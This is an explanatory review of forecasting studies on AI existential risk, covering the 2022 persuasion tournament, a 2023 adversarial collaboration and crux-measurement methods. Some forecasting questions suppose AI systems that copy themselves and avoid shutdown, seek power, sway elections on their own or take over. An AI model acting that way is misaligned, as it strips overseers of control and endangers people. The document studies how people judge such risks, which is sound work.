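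If the worried person and the skeptic each doubt their own story, their estimates could move closer together or further apart. The worried person's estimate might fall and the skeptic's rise. But the skeptic could just as reasonably notice how many steps the disaster needs and drop to 0.1%, while the worried person could decide that nobody understands these systems well enough to rule anything out and go up to 40%. Fernbach and colleagues could predict movement towards the middle because their scale had a neutral midpoint, which estimates of AI catastrophe lack.

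The organiser's wording could also push people's estimates down or up. If someone breaks a single route to disaster into five steps and gives each a 60% chance of following from the last, the whole route has about an 8% chance, which may be lower than they expected. Listing ten independent routes and giving each a 1% chance may produce a higher total than they expected, because the chance that at least one happens is about 10%.

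Experiments on other risks suggest that filling in a story can increase concern. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. These people felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 standard deviations in an experiment on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and 0.38 in one on a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). Their support for action was also higher, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. The AI supplied much of the concrete detail, so participants had less chance to notice gaps in their own knowledge. The experiments did not measure how likely people thought the risk was.

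The closest evidence on AI itself comes from a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 attendees' average estimate of the probability of AI existential risk rose by 6 percentage points. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Attendees did not have to explain a mechanism, so the rise shows only that a single event can change estimates, mostly in one direction.

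Organisers who ask forecasters to write down why they chose a number should word the question carefully. "Justify your forecast" is closer to asking for reasons than for a mechanism, and Crawford and Ruscio found that justifying a belief strengthens it. A skeptic who writes three good paragraphs defending a forecast of 1% may become more attached to that figure.

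## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk forecast together?

Researchers have twice asked people who disagree about AI catastrophe to forecast the same events and try to change each other's minds. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, few people changed their minds. A 2023 project gave 22 people more time and help, and the gap between the two sides' typical estimates shrank by about a fifth, though several participants attributed their change to the news rather than to their opponents' arguments.

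### A tournament that paid for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters to estimate the danger from nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and other threats. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute reverses these totals, but the experts' specialities (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate) add up to 80.

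The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so they also tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast.

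Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, but the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

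Months of discussion did little to close that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives for persuading others. Yet the two groups often made similar near-term forecasts. Superforecasters expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. The participants most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators.

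### Why so few people moved

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said they had waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind their forecast. Their dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous and often left notes that seemed hasty. Another had wanted to set up calls because they had never changed their mind in a comment thread. A third thought that declining effort had contributed, because experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, but that other causes mattered more. This participant wondered whether the strong team identities had made people stubborn.

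About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suggested that spending months debating existential risk with strangers appeals to people who are open to unorthodox ideas, and that such people may also find arguments for AI catastrophe more convincing. If so, the experts who stayed were more worried than experts in general, and perhaps harder to reassure.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament. They argue that the lack of movement would make more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought instead of weighing the evidence methodically. In their account, people do this more freely when there is little danger of an embarrassing result, as with a question about 2100. In support,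 they found that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. Those participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

However, someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the end of the century. That belief doesn't explain as easily why these participants overestimated other people's worry. The overestimate suggests that they had spent much of their time among people who agreed with them.

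The questions that divide the groups most will not resolve for a long time. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, all of them short-term.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions but did not. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not have been long enough to absorb them. Another critic, Peter McCluskey, took part and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

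The institute designed its next project partly to test such complaints, as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would test their views. It ran in April and May 2023, and its organisers published a report in 2024 and a peer-reviewed article in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025. According to the report, they recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well.

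The other 11 were "concerned" participants, whom the organisers expected to give AI at least a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work and paid for the project, and then by searching more widely. Many came through contacts in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. The tournament's experts had similar ties. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The concerned participants may therefore represent one community's case for worry better than the views of worried people in general.

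Before the discussions began, skeptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, along with other material on the risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Concerned participants had no comparable readings or sessions on the case for skepticism. The project therefore tested whether skeptics would change their minds more thoroughly than it tested whether concerned participants would.

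The two sides argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each person also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimate of the risk. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and everyone forecast the most promising ones.

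The organisers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31, both far more than an official could easily spare.

### The forecasts before and after

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economic output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

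| | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| People who raised their forecast | 6, including 1 who corrected a typo | 0 |
| People who lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

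The gap between the two groups' medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the data don't show that the skeptics as a group moved towards the concerned participants.

The discussions seem to have had even less effect when the participants' reasons are considered. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, just before the project began, and governments were starting to react. One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because they now thought a slowdown in AI research was more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species went extinct after humans arrived, one had shifted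 some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one, and one gave no reason.

But the effects of the news and the exercise are hard to separate. A participant who went from 21% to 18% explained that they had thought more deeply about regulation, which they had largely left out of their original reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues count this among the policy responses, but the change could also have come from the exercise, if forecasting makes people examine their beliefs. The project had no control group of similar people who gave estimates in April and May without taking part, so it can't show how much the news alone moved opinion. With 11 people on each side, one or two individuals could also shift a median noticeably.

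There is little sign that the exercise hardened people's views overall. Four skeptics lowered their estimates, which makes them more extreme by one measure, but no concerned participant became more worried. The estimates are single probabilities, so they don't measure whether anyone became more certain of their answer.

The skeptics' very low forecasts may also depend partly on the question format. In a separate survey for the 2022 tournament, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the percentage format had also affected the experts' forecasts. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who had already thought about the subject, and for superforecasters,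 who were used to thinking in probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem answered that even an effect a thousand times weaker would matter a great deal. An effect of that size would be much larger than the skeptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Small changes of view are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said the answer was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many came away with a more nuanced view of the problem.

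### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four hypotheses about why the disagreement lasted. One was that the two sides had not engaged properly or had misunderstood each other, as critics of the tournament suspected.

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups knew that skeptics thought extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for danger relied on theory without real examples. Both also knew that concerned participants thought AI was advancing quickly, that companies had reasons to be incautious, and that nobody knew how to make powerful systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the hypothesis that the groups disagreed because they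 misunderstood each other's arguments, which seems about right.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' list of the concerned side's arguments left out the first one on the concerned side's own list, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Only one concerned participant seems to have made this argument, but it matters because it would mean that survival is not the default outcome. The skeptics' leading argument was the opposite, that many things would have to go wrong before people died out. Skeptics also thought the concerned side relied more than it said it did on the argument that a small chance of an extreme disaster deserves great caution.

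Some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. People can also summarise an argument well without appreciating its strength, and coming to appreciate it may take longer than eight weeks.

Spending more time on the project did not clearly lead participants to change their forecasts more. Skeptics spent over twice as long on it as concerned participants and studied the opposing case in more depth, yet their median forecast barely changed. However, they started so close to zero that even a tenfold increase would have looked small next to the concerned group's five-point fall.

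### Do they expect different things by 2030?

A second possibility is that the two sides disagree about the near future. If so, they should agree about the risk once they both assume a particular event has happened. The organisers therefore collected conditional forecasts, such as the chance of existential catastrophe if an AI system proved able by 2030 to copy itself and avoid being shut down.

The two sides expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little of their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

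That result is evidence against any single near-term event being the main cause of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence against near-term expectations as a whole, because participants did not forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together. A skeptic might dismiss one alarming test result but take it seriously if a deadly accident and a failed attempt at regulation happened in the same year. The participants may also have missed the best questions. Even an accurate picture of the years to 2030 would leave out most of the period to 2100.

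### Agreement about the long run

The two sides' forecasts were much closer for the longer term. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 88%. But some skeptics thought that an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

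The two groups also nearly agreed on the chance of serious harm within the next thousand years. Concerned participants put it at 40% and skeptics at 30%. The harms included extinction, a 50% fall in population caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals, and human well-being dropping below 4 out of 10 because of such AI, accidents or misuse.

The two sides may have agreed more in the thousand-year survey because it gave AI far longer to do harm, because it counted milder harms, or both. Another set of forecasts helps separate these explanations. When participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, concerned participants gave 32% and skeptics gave 1%. So the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. Most of the agreement must come from the longer period or from including futures in which people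 are alive but miserable.

Skeptics spread their probability more evenly across the thousand years, whereas concerned participants put most of theirs before 2100. If the skeptics' 30% were spread perfectly evenly, only about 2% would fall before the end of this century. Concerned participants also expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future much sooner, with a median date of 2045, compared with 2450 for skeptics.

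Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that different long-term expectations drive the disagreement. The two sides differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. It is still unclear why the skeptics expect a long wait between AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work and AI that runs the world, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists this among the questions for further research. Nobody can check a thousand-year forecast, and participants on both sides stressed how little confidence they had in forecasts about the distant future.

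The gap may matter less for policy than it appears to, because many skeptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. An official who heard only that the two sides were still more than a hundredfold apart on existential catastrophe would miss that some skeptics also wanted action.

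### Beliefs that go beyond AI

The remaining hypothesis is that the disagreement about AI reflects a broader difference in worldview. Skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans came. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

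Forecasts on other subjects partly support this. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks. In the 2023 project, the median concerned participant gave an 11.5% chance of war between major powers by 2030, while the median skeptic gave 2%. But their medians on a question about Taiwan and China were close, at 30% and 25%, so concerned participants were not much more pessimistic on every question.

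Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether trust in long arguments is part of a worldview. One suggested that concerned participants might rely on such arguments only for AI, which could mean they were making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves. Nobody has built an AI more intelligent than humans, and no technology capable of killing more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, so skeptics can point to history. Anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which will take several steps.

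A third reader accepted this but did not think it helped the concerned side. They wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. They would have drawn a different lesson if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%. The reader also thought the two sides faced unequal pressures, because worried researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

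The weak point in this reply is the superforecasters' record, which is based mostly on questions that resolve within two years. That record does not show that they can recognise a sound argument about the end of the century.

Participants' worldviews also overlapped with their backgrounds, so the project's results can't separate the effects of the two. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants worked on AI or knew it well. Skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so the organisers wondered whether they were more conscientious by temperament. But people become superforecasters partly by working diligently through hundreds of questions, so these habits may have nothing to do with doubting AI catastrophe. To find out, researchers would also need to have worried superforecasters argue with skeptical AI researchers.

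## Which AI milestones would change each side's estimate of the risk?

Skeptics in the 2023 project expected to become more worried mainly if AI systems behaved dangerously in practice, or if technologies that could kill everyone came closer. Concerned participants' estimates depended more on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Near-term economic growth and most advances in AI capabilities would change neither side's estimate much. The project's organisers found this by measuring how good a crux each question was, meaning how much participants expected its answer to change their estimates.

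### Nobody can expect to be persuaded

People who forecast consistently cannot expect a milestone to push their estimate in a known direction. Let p be someone's current estimate of the risk, and c the probability they give the milestone. Their estimate will become p₁ if the milestone happens and p₀ if it does not. Then:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the two estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. If they expected a higher average, they would already have a reason to raise today's estimate.

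During a call, one skeptic in the project saw about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that "maybe that means my forecast is too low". Rosenberg and colleagues report that this person raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%. The skeptic later raised it tenfold again, admitting to "very little in the way of logic".

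By the same rule, even open-minded skeptics can expect only small changes in their estimates on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because a greater chance would by itself bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%.

### An invented milestone

Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some milestone a 10% chance of happening. If the skeptic would raise their estimate to 5% if it happened, they would have to lower it to about 0.56% if it did not. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and gives the milestone a 50% chance. They would raise their estimate to 28% if it happened and lower it to 12% if it did not.

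| | Now | If the milestone happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic's estimate | 1% | 5% | 0.56% |
| Concerned person's estimate | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Gap | 19 points | 23 points | 11.4 points |
| Ratio | 20 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 21.6 to 1 |

By the skeptic's odds, the gap should fall to 0.1 × 23 + 0.9 × 11.4 = 12.6 points on average. By the concerned person's odds, it should fall only to 17.2 points. On average, each expects their own estimate to stay the same and the other person's to move toward it. The skeptic expects averages of 1% for themselves and 13.6% for the concerned person, while the concerned person expects averages of 20% for themselves and 2.8% for the skeptic.

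If the milestone happens, the skeptic's estimate rises fivefold and the ratio between the two people's estimates shrinks, but the gap in percentage points grows. That gap matters to an official comparing the expected harm with the cost of a policy. The ratio is more useful for judging whether the skeptic has learned anything.

### How to measure a crux

Value of information measures how far the answer to one question should move a person's forecast on another. Rosenberg and colleagues define it with a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here called K:

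Value of information = c × K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(p₀, p)

K(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The logarithms are to base 10. K is the expected improvement in score from forecasting x instead of y, if x is right and forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. The organisers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

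A question scores well only if its answer would change the person's estimate and the person is unsure what the answer will be. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the project's published data and code, gives the example of a skeptic who put the risk at 3% and the chance of a certain level of AI-driven cyberattacks at 15%. The attacks would not have changed the skeptic's estimate, so the question scored zero. The organisers asked only for p, c and p₁, and worked out p₀ from the rule above. The institute's software for these measures, *voivod*, also has a version for people who supply all four numbers.

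People who are already nearly certain have little left to learn, so Rosenberg and colleagues also divide each value by the maximum possible for that person, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In the invented example, the milestone has a lower value for the skeptic (0.0023) than for the concerned person (0.0089), but it is a larger share of the skeptic's maximum (about 9%, compared with about 4% for the concerned person).

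Value of discrimination measures how far an answer should shrink the disagreement between two people, whose estimates are a and b:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

Value of discrimination = D(a, b) − [m × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Because the two people give the milestone different odds, m is based on the geometric mean of their odds. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1 give an m of 25%. The measure is positive if the answer should bring the two people closer together and negative if it should push them apart. The invented milestone would remove about 36% of the disagreement on this scale. Measured disagreement would fall even if the milestone happened and the gap in percentage points grew, because the measure also accounts for ratios. None of the real questions scored nearly as high for the typical pair.

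### What each side was waiting for

Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 candidate questions and about an hour on each of four more, some of which repeated an earlier question in more detail. The table shows the median answers to some of these questions. For comparison, the two groups' median estimates of the risk were 0.1% and 25% at the start. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's answers would be.

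| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / no | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is very likely by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% | 2% | 20% / 21% |
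| Evaluators find certain dangerous capabilities in leading AI systems | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 24% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 24% |
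| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

The skeptics' interest in lethal technology follows from their argument that killing everyone is hard. Many of them also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, so they would learn something if a developer had to shut down an expensive system for seeking power. By contrast, of the concerned participants' five best questions, four were about alignment or signs that it was failing, and one was about war.

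For each side, the most valuable question was whether their peers would change their minds. The question about superforecasters' opinions had 1.15% of the maximum value for the median skeptic, and the question about alignment researchers' opinions had 2.43% for the median concerned participant. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their risk estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign of surprising new evidence, rather than simply conform. If they are right, these questions stand in for evidence that nobody could yet describe.

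Most of the ranking is unreliable because each side had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the groups at random many times to see which results held. Concerned participants' top questions usually stayed near the top. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked higher in about three-quarters of the samples when compared with each other question, but much of the order below it was noise.

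Participants within each group also differed in ways the medians don't show. When the organisers picked out each participant's own best question, its typical value was 5.3% of the maximum for concerned participants and 9.5% for skeptics. An official trying to persuade a particular skeptic should therefore ask what would change that person's mind rather than rely on a list of what moves skeptics in general.

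### The question that brought people closest

The most promising question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would find certain capabilities that could make leading systems hard to control. This question, in its longer or shorter version, ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, compared with seven pairs for the next best question.

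In the typical pair, the skeptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the capabilities, the skeptic would have moved to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%. If evaluators did not find them, the estimates would have fallen to 0.196% and 19.4%. At a compromise probability of 22% that evaluators would find the capabilities, learning the result should remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, although averaging the gaps directly gives about 21.7.

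Nearly all of that movement comes from the concerned participant, and the gap narrows only if evaluators find nothing. Across the whole group, a positive finding would have made the median skeptic ten times more worried, but that skeptic gave it only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would mean dangerous systems were closer, while others thought it would show that evaluators could find such capabilities in time, making the world safer.

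The two sides' different odds also affected how much each expected the other to learn. Skeptics ranked this question eighth by how much they expected to learn from its answer. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated its value to skeptics using the concerned participants' odds, it rose to second, and its median value was over 100 times larger. The researchers suggest that the two sides could bet on such questions.

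Some answers would widen the gap. Learning whether alignment researchers had changed their minds would increase the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%, because the concerned participant would become more worried if they had not, while the skeptic would ignore the researchers either way. Organisers who want an answer that both sides will accept should not ask one side's experts to decide it.

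### Why growth, coding and mathematics did little

Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself, and whether the US government would require testing before release. Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

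Skeptics gave a 70% chance, and concerned participants a 65% chance, that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. Learning the answer had a value of zero for the median skeptic and 0.48% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. The values for the question about famous mathematical problems were similar, at zero and 0.29%. The median concerned participant would even have been slightly less worried if AI solved one than if it did not. Even a surprising advance in mathematics could therefore leave both sides' estimates of the risk almost unchanged.

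Participants also forecast whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Concerned participants gave this a 43% chance and skeptics 2%. It was the most valuable question for concerned participants, at 8.9% of the maximum, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Of the 22 participants, ten would have become more worried if it happened, eight less worried, and four neither more nor less worried. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

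A question sometimes scores low because it is poorly worded. Both groups cared whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves, yet two questions about this scored zero. One participant thought researchers could produce the required examples too easily for them to mean much.

The online essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently. If so, a shared list of questions written in one side's terms may leave out what matters most to the other, making their answers hard to compare. The essay suggests taking another person's breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities.

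### Asking experts for better questions

An earlier project tried to find better questions by interviewing experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes roughly hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewers asked each person to name an event that would greatly raise their estimate of the risk and that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain date, often 2030. They then asked what might follow it by 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of the next and of human extinction by 2100. Many experts said the interview made them think in new ways.

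The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shorter list. Eleven concerned experts answered a random selection from that shorter list. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

| Question | Date | Superforecasters: share of maximum | Experts: share of maximum |
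|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds badly | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main current AI method, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
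| AI investment is high while safety and political attention lag | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

As in the 2023 project, superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm and experts preferred questions about alignment. This is not independent confirmation, because all eight superforecasters had also taken part in that project. One person can also dominate these averages. The question about people losing access to basics scored 3.6% mostly because one superforecaster, who gave it a 0.5% chance, would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. On average, the others would hardly have changed their estimates. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

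Among questions resolving by 2030, superforecasters found the interview questions, as a group, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from public forecasting sites (p = 0.025). Questions about whether an AI could play chess in a certain way or make a film had almost no value. Those sites mostly choose questions that people find interesting in themselves, so it is unsurprising that questions designed to be informative scored higher. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since invited the public to forecast four of the best interview questions, each paired with the question about extinction.

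For the concerned experts, questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 were more informative than those resolving by 2030, averaging 5.9% of the maximum value compared with 0.63%. This weakens the case for relying on questions that resolve while an official is still in office, at least as a way to change concerned experts' minds.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered four of the questions together, giving a forecast for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers. Their average estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four bad events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. The 2023 project tested its cruxes only one at a time, so it could not have found a combined effect like this.

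The average estimate in this exercise was 0.94%, up from 0.25% earlier, because two people had raised theirs roughly fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether those two people had responded to several months of news or to thinking through the scenarios.

### Slow and rapid progress

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described whole futures instead of single milestones. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

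| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* reports an overall panel median of 2% for 2050, without assuming either slow or rapid progress. If those were the only two possibilities, a person who gave all three estimates would have to give rapid progress a 25% chance.

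The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, and roughly 30% if it was slow. Forecasts of smaller harms depended less on speed. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. The median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts. Both groups saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2035.

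### How a fivefold difference fits with weak cruxes

A forecaster could accept both the fivefold difference for 2100 and the finding that single milestones matter little. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 25% chance and accepts the panel's risk estimates of 10% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Their overall estimate is 4%, and learning which future will arrive is worth only about 8% of the maximum. They would still be far from knowing whether a catastrophe will happen.

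A single milestone is less informative because it can happen in either future. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of happening if progress is rapid and a 40% chance if it is slow, and it affects the forecaster's estimate only by indicating which future is more likely. The estimate then rises from 4% to 5.2% if the milestone happens and falls to 2.8% if it does not. The milestone's value is about 1% of the maximum, similar to many of the better cruxes in the 2023 project.

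The panel's figures describe the typical expert, while value of discrimination describes the gap between people who disagree. If rapid progress multiplied everyone's estimate by five, the gap in percentage points would also grow fivefold. The definitions of catastrophe differ too, since the 2023 project asked about extinction or permanent collapse.

The panel's figures also don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Forecasters did give a causal reason, that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But a future with rapid progress probably differs in other ways, such as how fiercely companies compete, and forecasters may have taken those into account. The same problem arose in 2023, when most participants seem to have considered everything a milestone might reveal about the world. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a forecaster could think a new AI law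 would reduce the risk and still become more worried after hearing it had passed, because governments might pass it only after something alarming had happened.

Conditional forecasts also do not prove how people will react. In 2023, participants twice considered a scenario in which two AI disasters happen close together, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said they would put the risk at 37% if this happened. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, below the 23% they gave if it did not happen. Thinking for longer may have led some of them to expect that such disasters would force governments to act. If people's answers can reverse within a few weeks, there is little reason to trust their forecasts of how they will react in 2030.

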